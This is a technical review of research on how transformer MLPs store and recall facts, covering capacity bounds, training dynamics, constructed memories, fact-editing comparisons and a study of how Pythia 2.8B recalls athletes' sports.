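No design can do much better on random facts. In Theorem 7, each of N questions gets an answer drawn at random from M possibilities. A learner sees the table, writes down B bits, and later has to answer from those bits alone. Each answer takes log M bits to specify (with the logarithm to base 2) and reveals nothing about the others, so a loss of zero requires

B ≥ N log M.

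Storing 10,000 facts, each with 10,000 possible answers, takes at least about 133,000 bits. A memory comes within logarithmic factors of this limit if its number of parameters grows almost linearly with the number of facts and each parameter uses a few bits.

Precision matters because a parameter with unlimited digits could hold any amount of information. Earlier constructions by others memorise N labels with about √N parameters, but each parameter needs about √N bits, so the total is still about N bits. Nichani and colleagues consider such networks unwieldy and hard to learn. Their proof that low precision is enough covers the linear memory of Theorem 1, not the MLP.

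Theorem 8 gives the corresponding bound for the subject-relation task. If c is a constant between 0 and 1 and the vocabulary has K tokens, the model needs at least

SR log D + (1 − c) RD log(K/D) bits.

The first term is the number of bits needed to choose each answer from its relation's list, and the second is the number needed to specify the lists themselves. With 10,000 subjects, 100 relations, eight answers per relation and 50,000 tokens, the first term is 3 million bits and the second is at most about 10,000, so nearly all the information is in which subject goes with which answer.

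These bounds assume that the answers are random, so facts that help to predict one another could take up less space. Like Theorem 1, the bounds do not count the embeddings. Trained embeddings can hold part of the information, as in the smaller models of *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026).

### Relations first, subjects later

Lists are also the first thing a model learns. Nichani and colleagues analysed training in a much simpler transformer, with no MLP and no softmax in attention. They made all embeddings perpendicular, so d equals the vocabulary size and there is no cross-talk. They then followed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the full distribution of sequences.

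Theorem 5 proves that the loss goes to zero. Theorem 6 describes an earlier stage, when the model's predictions depend almost entirely on the relation. It covers the case where S is much larger than R and the weights start out very small. If the model is asked for the capital of France at this stage, it returns a random capital. Nichani and colleagues call this stage hallucination because the answer is plausible but usually wrong.

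The model learns relations before subjects because each relation appears more often. A given relation occurs in one of every R sequences, and a given subject in only one of every S. Small weights grow roughly exponentially at a rate that depends on this frequency, so the weights for relations become large while those for subjects are still close to zero.

In an experiment with 16 subjects, four relations and eight answers per relation, the loss had two plateaus before it reached zero. The model spread its predictions over all 32 answers during the first plateau, and over the eight that fitted the relation during the second. Theorem 6 would require at least 128 subjects for these values of R and D, so the second plateau also occurs well outside the conditions the proof covers. It also appeared in a model with softmax attention and random embeddings.

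More realistic models behave similarly. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on made-up biographies. It quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was, then stopped improving for a long time before learning anything about individual people. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. When they trained new models with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from learning to attend to the name. This is consistent with the simplified model, in which the attention to a subject and the answers stored for it each limit how fast the other grows.

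The delay also depends on the optimiser. Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, proved that under gradient flow with S subjects and R relations, the subject part of the prediction takes about √(S/R) times as long as the relation part to reach the same accuracy. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, it takes about twice as long. For an idealised version of Muon, the ratio is close to 1 for any S and R.

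They also trained a small Pythia model with 35 million parameters on six attributes of 8,192 fictional people. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, errors about the person barely fell for the first 10,000 steps. With Muon they fell much earlier, but all the optimisers reached similar accuracy after about 30,000 steps.

### Training with overlapping embeddings

Theorems 5 and 6 show that training finds a solution, but only with perpendicular embeddings, which make a large capacity impossible. Vural and colleagues prove a trade-off between sequence length, parameters and training examples for random embeddings, but their task is simpler in other respects. Each sequence has L random tokens, one of which carries a special marker vector. Each of the N possible tokens has its own answer, and the model must return the marked token's answer.

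The model consists of attention and an MLP whose random first layer stays fixed, as in the basic construction for Theorem 2. Training takes three gradient steps. The first stores a rough version of the facts in the output weights, with noise from all the unmarked tokens. The second uses this rough version to make attention respond to the marker. The third updates the output weights again, now that attention selects the right token.

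The second step is the difficult one, because the signal that points to the marker has to exceed several kinds of noise. For MLPs that are not extremely wide, the main one is noise from the random first layer. With n training examples, the model then succeeds if

n·d·√m ≥ N·L²

up to logarithms, provided md is also at least N. More examples, larger embeddings and a wider MLP can thus compensate for each other, while the requirement grows with the square of the sequence length.

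Suppose there are 10,000 facts, about as many training examples, and an MLP with m = d². Ignoring constants and logarithms, the condition becomes d ≥ L. For L = 10, the storage limit is stricter than this condition, and md can be close to the optimum of 10,000. For L = 100, d must be at least 100, so md rises to 1 million, a hundred times the optimum. A hundred times as many examples would bring md back to about 10,000. The trained models of Vural and colleagues followed the same pattern.

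Some of the extra requirement may come from stopping training after three steps. In further experiments with an attention-only model, training with Adam for 16 passes over the data brought the capacity close to the optimum even for long sequences, and smaller batches also helped. Shorter sequences and more data still made learning easier. Vural and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed by a wider class of methods that rely on the initial attention outputs. This bound is weaker than the condition above, but it suggests that the trade-off is not due only to their training procedure.

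Of these results, the three-step proof comes closest to connecting capacity with training, but it does not cover training both MLP layers or questions made up of a subject and a relation.

### Learning to use a finished memory

In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) built an MLP that already contains the facts, froze it, and trained only the attention layer to use it. A typical prompt would be "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model has to infer from the examples that the relation is nationality, and then look up Curie's. It outputs the relation first and then the answer, and the training data contain both.

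The same MLP serves both steps. Given the embeddings of any two parts of a fact, it returns the third. For example, it returns the relation when given the subject and the answer. To keep the analysis simple, Huang and colleagues use perpendicular embeddings and three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer. This makes the MLP closer to a table with separate entries than to the compact memory of Theorem 2.

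The model cannot identify the relation if it attends equally to Einstein, Germany, Newton and England, because the MLP then receives their sum, which would be the same if Einstein were paired with England and Newton with Germany. Early in training, attention moves towards this even split and gets stuck between the two possible relations until a small random disturbance allows it to leave. In the simplest case, with three subjects, it ends up giving equal weight to the two members of each pair but more weight to one pair than to the other, which distinguishes the correct pairing from the swapped one.

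Huang and colleagues proved that this training reaches at least 99 percent accuracy with high probability. The number of example sequences it needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects, so the model can learn to use facts that never appeared in those examples. In their experiments, eight sequences were often enough. The proof applies to a model whose attention weights depend only on a token's position, and it assumes the model is given the relation as an intermediate step during training. Without that step, this restricted model could not get more than a third of the answers right.

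They also repeated the experiment with an MLP that had learned its facts by gradient descent, using eight subjects, eight answers and 64 relations. Attention developed the same pairwise pattern, even when they trained the whole attention layer.

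## Facts per parameter in trained models, and a constructed MLP that scales alike

The theorems of Nichani and colleagues describe how storage capacity grows with a model's size, but not how many facts a model of a given size will hold. Other researchers have measured how much trained language models store, in bits per parameter. For example, a birthplace chosen at random from 200 cities counts as log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

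### Two bits and 3.6 bits

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2-style transformers on biographies of fictional people. Each person had a random birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer, which together come to about 48 bits. They calculated how much of this information a model had learned from its loss. Across a wide range of sizes, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

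Less training lowered the figure, to about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Junk text in the training data reduced capacity the most. When it made up seven-eighths of the data and each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge. Adding a special token to the start of every biography, which let the model recognise the useful text, recovered most of this loss.

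Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models without any MLP layers. After 1,000 exposures, these models still stored close to 2 bits per parameter, so reaching this capacity is not evidence that a model stores its facts in MLPs.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation of any kind. They trained transformers on sequences of random tokens, where a model can only beat chance by memorising. As they added data, total memorisation rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised this limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity, then relied more on general patterns as the data increased further.

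The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit by which a model predicts a training sequence better than chance. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models must also learn English sentence structure and connect each answer to a name, whereas a model that memorises a random sequence only has to continue it from its beginning. The figure of 2 bits is therefore the closer match for theories of fact storage, but it covers the whole transformer, not just the MLPs.

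A constant number of bits per parameter also gives the theory a scaling to match. If N facts each have N possible answers, they contain about N log N bits, so a model needs a number of parameters proportional to N log N to store them. At 2 bits per parameter, a fact with 10,000 possible answers (13.3 bits) takes about seven parameters.

The guarantee for the earlier MLP construction is much weaker. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports that it exceeds this target by a factor of up to log^11 N, which is about 40 billion for 10,000 facts, using natural logarithms. The construction does far better in practice than this worst case, but the proof does not explain why trained models are so efficient.

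### A short code for every answer

Dugan and colleagues closed most of this gap with a two-step MLP. An encoder turns each key into a short code for its value, and a decoder expands the code into a d-dimensional vector that scores highest with that value.

The encoder is a *gated* MLP, the type that most current language models use. Each neuron has two input vectors, a_i and g_i, and its activation is the product σ(g_i·x)(a_i·x). Dugan and colleagues choose the vectors g_i at random. The output then depends linearly on the vectors a_i, so they can be found by solving a system of linear equations. For each number in the code, the system has N equations, one per key. Each neuron supplies d unknowns, so N/d neurons are enough, with about 2N parameters in total. The equations have a solution for almost any set of keys.

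The code can be much shorter than d numbers because the decoder only has to make the right answer score higher than the others. The decoder is a random matrix, and random projections roughly preserve the dot products that determine which answer scores highest. The code then needs a length proportional to log M, which brings the total to about N log M parameters. With a code of d numbers, the encoder could output the value itself, but this would take about 2Nd parameters.

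The length of the code also depends on how easy the values are to tell apart, which Dugan and colleagues measure by their *decodability*, ρ. For each answer, they find the output vector that best separates it from the closest other answer, and ρ is the smallest of these separations. The best output can differ from the value itself. For example, if one answer has the value (1, 0) and another has (2, 0), the output (1, 0) gives them scores of 1 and 2, so the second answer scores higher. To select the first, the MLP has to output a vector such as (−1, 0), which gives scores of −1 and −2.

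The construction's parameter count grows as N log M/ρ². In experiments, ρ predicted how large an MLP had to be to store a fixed number of facts, with an R² above 0.97. This held for both the constructed MLPs and those trained by gradient descent, so the arrangement of the values seems to limit trained networks too.

For values spread evenly in all directions, the new MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction, but still about 20 times more than trained MLPs. When Dugan and colleagues kept the two-step design but trained the encoder and decoder by gradient descent, the gap shrank to about four times. Much of the original gap therefore came from the particular weights, not from the short code.

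### Squaring the overlap between keys

A second construction, by largely the same group, stays closer to the sum of outer products, which is also known as a Hebbian memory. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use a *bilinear* MLP, which is a gated MLP without σ:

F(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx).

The symbol ⊙ means that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry. A is now one of the MLP's input matrices and no longer the linear memory of the earlier sections. A and G each have m rows, a_i and g_i, filled with random Gaussian numbers. All the facts are in B, whose columns are the output vectors of the neurons:

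b_i = (1/m) Σ_x u_f(x) (a_i·e_x)(g_i·e_x).

As in the basic construction by Nichani and colleagues, every neuron's output vector blends the values of all N facts. Reading out a fact gives

F(e_x) = Σ_x' u_f(x') K(e_x', e_x),

where K is the average over all neurons of (a_i·e_x')(a_i·e_x)(g_i·e_x')(g_i·e_x). The average of (a_i·e_x')(a_i·e_x) over random vectors a_i is e_x'·e_x, and the same is true for g_i. Since the two vectors are independent, K is close to (e_x'·e_x)² when there are many neurons. A function like K, which measures the similarity of two inputs, is called a *kernel*. In the linear memory, the kernel is simply the dot product.

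The right fact has a kernel value of about 1. For any other fact, the exact squared overlap is about 1/d, but with a limited number of neurons the random error of about 1/√m is usually larger. As in the earlier construction, this error leads to cross-talk of about √(N/(md)). Garcia and colleagues then bound the worst case over all facts and all rival answers, which adds a logarithm. For isotropic keys and values, the smallest margin is, with high probability, at least

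1 − C √(N log N/(md)).

Storing four times as many facts thus roughly doubles the cross-talk, and making the MLP four times as wide halves it. The constant C is unspecified, so the formula predicts how the margin changes but not when it reaches zero. In experiments, the measured margins fit the predicted curve with an R² of at least 0.97.

The margin is positive if md exceeds C² N log N, so the number of parameters needed grows as N log N, the same rate as in trained models. The formula applies while m is smaller than about d². Beyond that width, the squared overlaps become the main source of cross-talk, and extra neurons no longer help. The construction can therefore store at most about d³ facts, ignoring logarithms, or about a billion for d = 1,000.

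No kernel with m neurons can have much less cross-talk than the random kernel if its design does not depend on the values. The activations for N keys are N vectors in an m-dimensional space, and when N is much larger than m, their squared overlaps must average at least about 1/m. The random kernel is already close to this minimum.

### Better weights without gradient descent

Garcia and colleagues also built two improved versions. The first corrects for correlations between the neurons' activations, which make some combinations of neurons respond strongly to many keys at once. It multiplies B by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, a step called *whitening*. This is equivalent to fitting the output weights to the values by least squares, apart from a tiny correction for numerical stability.

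The second version also adapts the input weights to the facts. It starts from random matrices and uses ordinary least squares to fit G with A and B fixed, then to fit A with the new G. Finally, it computes a new, whitened B.

To compare the versions, Garcia and colleagues searched for the narrowest MLP that returned every fact in a random table correctly. They used embedding dimensions d of 64, 90 and 128, and up to d² facts, or 16,384 for the largest dimension. The earlier construction needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the version with adapted input weights. That version needed 6 to 10 times as many as MLPs trained by gradient descent.

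The construction therefore matches the growth rate of trained MLPs but not their efficiency. The margin bound also does not cover the best-performing versions, since the theorem assumes random input weights and no whitening.

The matching growth rate is also not evidence that trained MLPs store facts in this way, because the design with a short code has the same rate when embeddings are isotropic. In that design, each neuron helps compute one number of the code instead of adding a blend of complete values.

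### Rewriting any MLP as a memory

Garcia and colleagues also prove a more general result, which gives their paper its title. Any MLP with one hidden layer can be written as F(x) = Bφ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of the m neurons' activations. Take N inputs x_1, …, x_N and record the MLP's output F(x_j) for each. Then compute the matrix

S = (1/N) Σ_j φ(x_j) φ(x_j)^T,

which describes how the activations vary together. If S has an inverse, then for every input z,

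F(z) = (1/N) Σ_j F(x_j) K(x_j, z), with K(x, z) = φ(x)^T S^(−1) φ(z).

The right-hand side is a memory that stores each output F(x_j) under the input x_j and uses the kernel K to compare new inputs with the stored ones. The MLP and this memory give the same output for every input, including those outside the N examples.

The proof is to replace F(x_j) with Bφ(x_j), which turns the sum into B S S^(−1) φ(z). S and S^(−1) cancel, leaving Bφ(z), the original MLP.

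S has an inverse only if the examples produce m linearly independent activation vectors, which requires at least as many examples as neurons. The examples can otherwise be anything, including facts or random inputs, which limits what we can learn from the theorem about a trained model. Garcia and colleagues use the theorem mainly to justify their approach, because it reduces designing a good fact-storing MLP to choosing a good kernel.

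### When keys or values crowd together

The embeddings in language models are not isotropic. They tend to share certain directions, which makes them overlap more than random vectors would. For arbitrary keys and values, Garcia and colleagues replace the margin bound with

C·S_sig − P_key P_val P_align √(N log N/(md)).

The four new quantities can be computed from the embeddings and the MLP's kernel:

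| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| S_sig | How strong the signal of the right answer is, in the worst case |
| P_key | How strongly a query also activates other facts |
| P_val | How much other values interfere with telling the right answer from a rival |
| P_align | How far the facts that a query activates are also the ones whose values interfere |

The three penalties are scaled to stay near 1 for isotropic embeddings. They multiply the cross-talk, so the number of parameters needed to guarantee a given margin grows with their square. If crowded keys double P_key, for example, the MLP needs four times as many parameters for the same guarantee.

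The bound can be too pessimistic for related facts. Suppose neighbouring towns have similar keys, and the regions they belong to have similar values. A query for one town then also activates facts about its neighbours, but their values may raise the right region's score more than a distant region's. P_align depends on the size of the alignment but not its direction, so it treats this helpful cross-talk as harmful.

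To test the bound, Garcia and colleagues stretched random keys and values along a common direction. The bound tracked the measured margins with an R² of at least 0.95, although these MLPs stored only 128 facts. In larger tests, stretching the keys and values by a factor of 2.5 made every kind of MLP less efficient. The version with adapted input weights still needed only 4 to 8 times as many parameters as trained MLPs. The earlier construction and the unwhitened bilinear MLP followed the N log N growth rate less closely.

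They also ran Wikipedia text through a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and recorded 500,000 input-output pairs from the MLP in its 14th layer, halfway through the model. For each test, they picked some of these pairs at random and built a whitened bilinear MLP to store them. With 512 to 16,384 pairs and a target of 98 percent recall, the number of parameters again grew roughly as N log N.

This experiment is the closest the construction has come to a pretrained model. The embeddings are realistic, but the pairs come from arbitrary positions in the text, so they are not facts in the ordinary sense. Qwen's own MLP already computes each output from its input, so the pairing is not arbitrary either. The experiment shows that the construction works with real embeddings, but not whether Qwen stores anything in a similar way.

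### Why a positive margin is not enough

An MLP on its own receives the exact key, but in a transformer it receives the output of attention, which also contains traces of other tokens. Garcia and colleagues tested the effect of these traces with sequences that contain one key among meaningless tokens and end with a query marker, at which the model has to return the key's value.

They first trained an attention layer to pick out the key, then froze it and added MLPs of different widths, already trained by gradient descent on 2,048 facts. Given exact keys, an MLP returned every fact as soon as its smallest margin was positive. The complete transformer still made mistakes at that point and became accurate only with wider MLPs, whose margins were clearly larger.

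The reason is that an error in the key changes all the kernel values at once. If attention's output differs from the key by at most ε, the margin can fall by an amount proportional to

ε √(N log N/d),

multiplied by the kernel's Lipschitz constant, which says how fast the kernel can change as its input moves. The transformer is certain to answer correctly if the original margin is larger than this loss. In experiments, the margin did fall linearly as ε grew, and the error in attention's output increased with the number of distracting tokens.

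Garcia and colleagues conclude that a transformer block can store facts at the optimal rate if attention noise stays bounded. But the bound gets stricter as the number of facts grows, so their guarantee requires attention to become more precise as the MLP stores more. With d = 128, going from 2,048 to 8,192 facts more than halves the error that the theorem allows, even with the same Lipschitz constant.

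Increasing an MLP's capacity can also make it harder for a transformer to use. Dugan and colleagues found that whitening the value embeddings, which spreads them more evenly, made their constructed MLPs up to 32 times smaller when the values were hard to tell apart. But whitening also raised the MLP's Lipschitz constant, and transformers then had more trouble retrieving the facts. Partial whitening gave up some capacity in exchange for more reliable retrieval.

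### Storage inside a transformer block

To measure an MLP's capacity inside a transformer, Garcia and colleagues froze an MLP that already stored the facts and trained the attention layer around it. The attention layer might have memorised the answers instead of using the MLP, so after training they replaced the MLP with one that stored different facts. They counted the model as successful only if it returned all the new answers without further training.

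By this standard, the earlier construction needed 15 to 63 times as many parameters as the version with adapted input weights. That version needed at most three times as many as trained MLPs, a smaller difference than when the MLPs were used alone. One possible reason is that trained MLPs also need extra width to withstand noise, but the experiments do not test this.

The result depends on changes to the transformer. Garcia and colleagues removed the residual connection after attention so that information could not bypass the MLP. They also fixed attention's value and output matrices so that attention could not store facts in them. Dugan and colleagues made similar changes and expect that these can be relaxed.

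With the same changes, the models stored two to eight times more facts when they only had to answer 99 percent of their training questions correctly. The lower threshold may account for part of the increase, but Garcia and colleagues think that attention was helping to store the facts. This agrees with the results of Nichani and colleagues, whose models could make up for a smaller MLP with more attention parameters.

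### Changing facts by replacing the MLP

If an MLP contains the facts and the rest of the transformer only uses them, replacing the MLP should change which facts the model outputs. Garcia and colleagues call this replacement *MLP swapping*. They tested it on 16,384 pairs of books and authors, written in 16 phrasings, such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". Every title and author's name was a single token.

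The model had one transformer layer, with d = 256 and a frozen MLP of width 512 that held the facts. A second, small trainable component could learn the sentence patterns, and the model learned how much to rely on each. To edit facts, Garcia and colleagues trained a new MLP on the complete revised table and replaced the old one with it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

They compared this with three methods that adjust existing weights, called ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Each method had to assign new authors to 1,638 books, or 10 percent of the table:

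| Method | Changed facts correct | Other facts still correct | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.482 | 0.766 | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| ROME | 0.834 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies shown and the accuracy on new phrasings of the changed facts, so one low accuracy makes it low. ROME inserted most of the new authors but destroyed nearly all the other facts, while MEMIT preserved the other facts but inserted almost none of the new authors. AlphaEdit scored 0.924 when only 2 percent of the facts had to change. When 10 percent had to change, MLP swapping raised the model's perplexity on the remaining words by about 2 percent, meaning it predicted them slightly worse.

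MLP swapping used more information than the other methods. Garcia and colleagues had the complete table of facts and every key, and they rebuilt the whole memory from scratch. The other methods had to change some facts in a memory where all facts share the same weights. Nobody has such a table for a pretrained model, and no single component is known to contain all the facts and nothing else.

The score of 0.999 also comes from an MLP trained by gradient descent. With a constructed MLP, which had to be twice as wide, swapping scored above 0.98 and the best other method scored 0.847.

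These sizes allow a rough comparison with the measurements in language models. The trained MLP has about 393,000 parameters and stores 16,384 facts of up to 14 bits each, or a little over half a bit per parameter. The constructed MLP stores about half as much per parameter. Both rates are below the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, but Garcia and colleagues were not trying to find the smallest MLP that could do the task.

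The experiment also shows that the margin matters. An MLP of the same size trained with the usual cross-entropy loss returned every author correctly on its own, but the transformer that used it was right only about 90 percent of the time. The MLP that worked had learned to reproduce each author's full value vector, not just to give the right author the highest score.

### What "optimal" means here

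Garcia and colleagues describe the storage capacity of their MLP as information-theoretically optimal. The MLP uses N log N parameters to store N facts, and the lower bound for N facts with M possible answers is N log M bits. If there are as many answers as facts and each parameter holds a constant number of bits, this bound also comes to about N log N parameters.

The proof for the constructed MLP does not meet this condition. It treats the parameters as real numbers with unlimited precision, then shows that the MLP still stores the facts if each parameter is rounded to a number of bits proportional to log d. The total is therefore about N log N · log d bits, which exceeds the minimum by a logarithmic factor (log d is about 10 for d = 1,000). Fewer bits may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

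"Optimal" also refers only to the growth rate. An MLP ten times larger than necessary for every N is still optimal in this sense, so the claim is compatible with the sixfold to tenfold difference from trained MLPs.

The theorem also assumes isotropic keys and values and a separate random value for every fact. For other embeddings, the rate holds only up to the penalties, which can be large and grow with N. In the main capacity tests, every question likewise had its own answer, so the tests do not cover tables in which thousands of athletes share a few sports. As in the earlier theorems, the parameter count excludes the embeddings.

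Garcia and colleagues state that their analysis currently applies to constructed MLPs in single-layer transformers. They suggest extending it to pretrained models by studying how the geometry of real embeddings affects the kernels that MLPs learn. Models with several layers would also let researchers study more realistic kinds of editing and questions that require more than one fact.

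## How Pythia 2.8B recalls athletes' sports

Unlike Garcia and colleagues, who built their own memories, researchers who study a pretrained model first have to find the memory and work out how it operates. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) made the main attempt in *Fact Finding*, which studies how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the lookup to five MLP layers, but after six to seven person-months of work they gave up on explaining how those layers perform it.

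The team, at Google DeepMind, wanted a task for which a model would probably use superposition. Facts suit this purpose because there are always more of them to learn, and a model rarely needs two at the same token. Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's, for example, can share neurons because a model never has to recall both at once. Facts about people also require a model to combine tokens, because a first name or surname alone often doesn't identify someone, as with Adam Smith, Adam Driver and Will Smith. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suspected, however, that their model linked tennis to the first name Serena alone, but basketball and baseball to the full names of Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth.

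### The athletes and the prompts

Pythia 2.8B has 32 layers, an embedding dimension d of 2,560 and about 10,000 neurons in each MLP. It was the smallest model that could accurately recall the sports of a large number of athletes. Each prompt gave one example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by a question such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The example made the model much more accurate. Without it, Pythia gave a high probability to continuations such as "his" or "her". The team chose golf because it was not one of the three possible answers, which were baseball, basketball and American football.

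The Google DeepMind team started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata, a public database, and kept about 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 percent. The team acknowledges that this filter probably introduced some bias. If the model had learned nothing about 1,000 of the athletes and guessed one of three sports for each, about 333 guesses would be right, and a filter that only checked for correct answers would count them as stored facts. The 50 percent threshold removes low-probability guesses, but a correct guess still passes if the model gave it a probability above 50 percent.

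The filter also guarantees that the full model's accuracy is 100 percent. The accuracies below therefore measure how well a simplified version reproduces the model's correct answers, not how many athletes the model has learned about.

### From the answer back to the name

The team worked backwards from the output. For each attention head and MLP layer, they replaced its output at the last token of the prompt with its output for an athlete who plays a different sport. They let this change affect the final scores directly, but not through later layers. Few components had a noticeable effect. The six most important heads mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name, and their outputs moved the scores towards the right sport without further processing. The vector at the name must therefore already contain the sport when these heads attend to it.

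The most important head was L16H20 (head 20 in layer 16, counting from zero). It passes the sport from the name to the end of the prompt, and it also adds information at the name itself that the other five heads then pick up. Some of those heads are specialised. L19H24, for example, was consistently important only for baseball players. Nanda and colleagues also cite Chughtai and others, who found that such heads extract an athlete's sport even when the question is about something else.

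A head that attends to a single position applies a fixed linear map to the vector there. If O is the map of L16H20, x is the vector at the name, x̄ is the average of such vectors over all athletes, and t_y is the output vector of the token for sport y, then the head contributes

t_y·O(x − x̄)

to the score of y. The team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with these three scores and picked the highest. Accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent. Part of the loss arose because L16H20 attends to an earlier token for some athletes, perhaps because four tokens of a five-token name are enough to identify them.

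This classifier works like a linear probe, but its weights come from the model instead of from training on the athletes, so it cannot overfit to their names. It also measures information in the form that L16H20 uses. When the team applied it to earlier layers, it was already about 90 percent accurate after layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. The MLPs in layers 8, 11 and 13 still had a strong effect on L16H20. The team interprets these layers as strengthening an answer that earlier layers already found.

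### Five MLP layers and the sum of two names

To simplify the path from the name to layer 6, the team first removed the context, giving the model only a start-of-text token and the name. The classifier could still read the sport with slightly lower accuracy, so the model looks it up whether or not the text is about sports. The team then replaced the outputs of all attention layers from layer 2 onwards with their averages, which also did little damage. But removing attention layer 0 or 1 destroyed recall, because these layers combine the parts of the name.

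With both changes, accuracy was 94 percent if the remaining MLPs continued up to layer 15, and 85 percent if they stopped at layer 6. The team chose layer 6 partly for convenience. They could have stopped anywhere between layers 4 and 15, but the gains from each extra layer shrank after about layer 5.

The first two layers turned out to be simple as well. In Pythia, the attention and the MLP of a layer work in parallel on the same input, so MLP 0 receives only the embedding of the current token. Its output depends on nothing else, and a second table of embeddings could replace it. Ablating MLP 1 cost about four percentage points. For names of exactly two tokens, the team also fixed the attention weights at their averages, after which the vector that enters layer 2 is

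x = p(first name) + q(surname) + constant.

Here p and q are two lookup tables with one vector per token. The tables differ, so "Duncan" has one vector as a first name and another as a surname. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 each add their output to x, and the three-way classifier predicts the sport from the result. This reduced model is correct for 86 percent of the athletes with two-token names.

| What remains of the model | Correct sport |
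|---|---|
| Everything | 100%, by selection |
| Layers 0 to 15, then the classifier from L16H20 | 98% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2, MLPs up to layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, with MLPs up to layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, with MLP 1 also ablated | 81% |
| Two-token names only, as a sum of two vectors, MLPs 2 to 6 | 86% |

The last figure is higher than the one before it because it covers only the shorter names.

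The sum is an awkward key for an associative memory because athletes who share a first name or surname have similar keys, yet the five MLPs somehow have to produce unrelated answers for them. If the vectors for first names and surnames are equally long and perpendicular to one another, the keys of Michael Jordan and Michael Smith have a cosine similarity of 0.5, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random vectors with 2,560 dimensions.

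Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit and found that the result depended heavily on the kind of ablation. They kept the circuit's connections and replaced the activity on all others. When they used activity from an athlete with a different sport instead of averages, accuracy dropped to 0 percent. That is worse than the 33 percent expected from guessing, because the replacement activity supplies evidence for a wrong sport. They do not think this refutes the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the sport, not to list every component that contributes to the answer. In a post with the same title, they add that ablating the circuit itself destroyed recall with both methods, so it seems to contain the right part of the model.

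Their version of the circuit differed from the original. According to the documentation of their code, auto_circuit's *Sports players official*, they used three-token names to get more examples and had to decide for themselves exactly which connections belonged to the circuit. They also included the MLPs up to layer 15.

### Can single neurons combine the two names?

The simplest way to combine two names is the AND gate from the Michael Jordan example. But with one such neuron per athlete, there would be no superposition, so the Google DeepMind team tested a version in which each neuron responds to several athletes and each athlete activates several neurons. They called it *single-step detokenisation* because each neuron turns the tokens of a name directly into facts about the person.

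A neuron of this kind could compute

σ(Michael + Tim + Jordan + Duncan − 1),

where each name counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and 0 for Michael Smith. It is also 1 for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, which is a mistake, and the neuron's output vector has to contain facts about both players at once. According to the hypothesis, these errors wash out because each athlete activates a different set of neurons. All of Jordan's neurons support the facts about Jordan, while only some of them support the facts about any other player.

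If this is right, no neuron depends on another's output, and a single wide layer could replace all five. To test this, the team cut the connections between pairs of MLPs by replacing the part of one MLP's output that reaches a later MLP with its average over athletes. They left the connection to the read-out heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the connection started at MLP 2. The drop was clearer in the model's loss than in its accuracy, which is normal when many components support the same answer, because removing one lowers the answer's probability but rarely changes which sport ranks first.

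The test does not rule out every version of the hypothesis. MLP 2 might do something trivial, such as doubling the surname vector, and later layers might have adapted to the doubled vector. Cutting the connection would then cause damage even though MLP 2 had not looked anything up.

A second prediction is that a neuron that detects "Michael" and "Jordan" should matter equally for everything the model has stored about Michael Jordan. The team found nine facts about him that Pythia could complete, listed in a footnote to the Google DeepMind post. They include his sport, the Chicago Bulls, the number 23, the film *Space Jam*, the state where he went to college and the year he entered the NBA. The team ablated each neuron in MLPs 2 to 6 separately at the "Jordan" token and recorded how the log probability of each answer changed.

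For almost every pair of facts about Jordan, the correlation between the neurons' effects was very low. The only moderate correlation was between the facts answered by 1984, the year he entered the NBA, and 1992, the year of one of his Olympic appearances. The team suspect this is because both answers are years. Different facts about Jordan thus seem to depend on different neurons.

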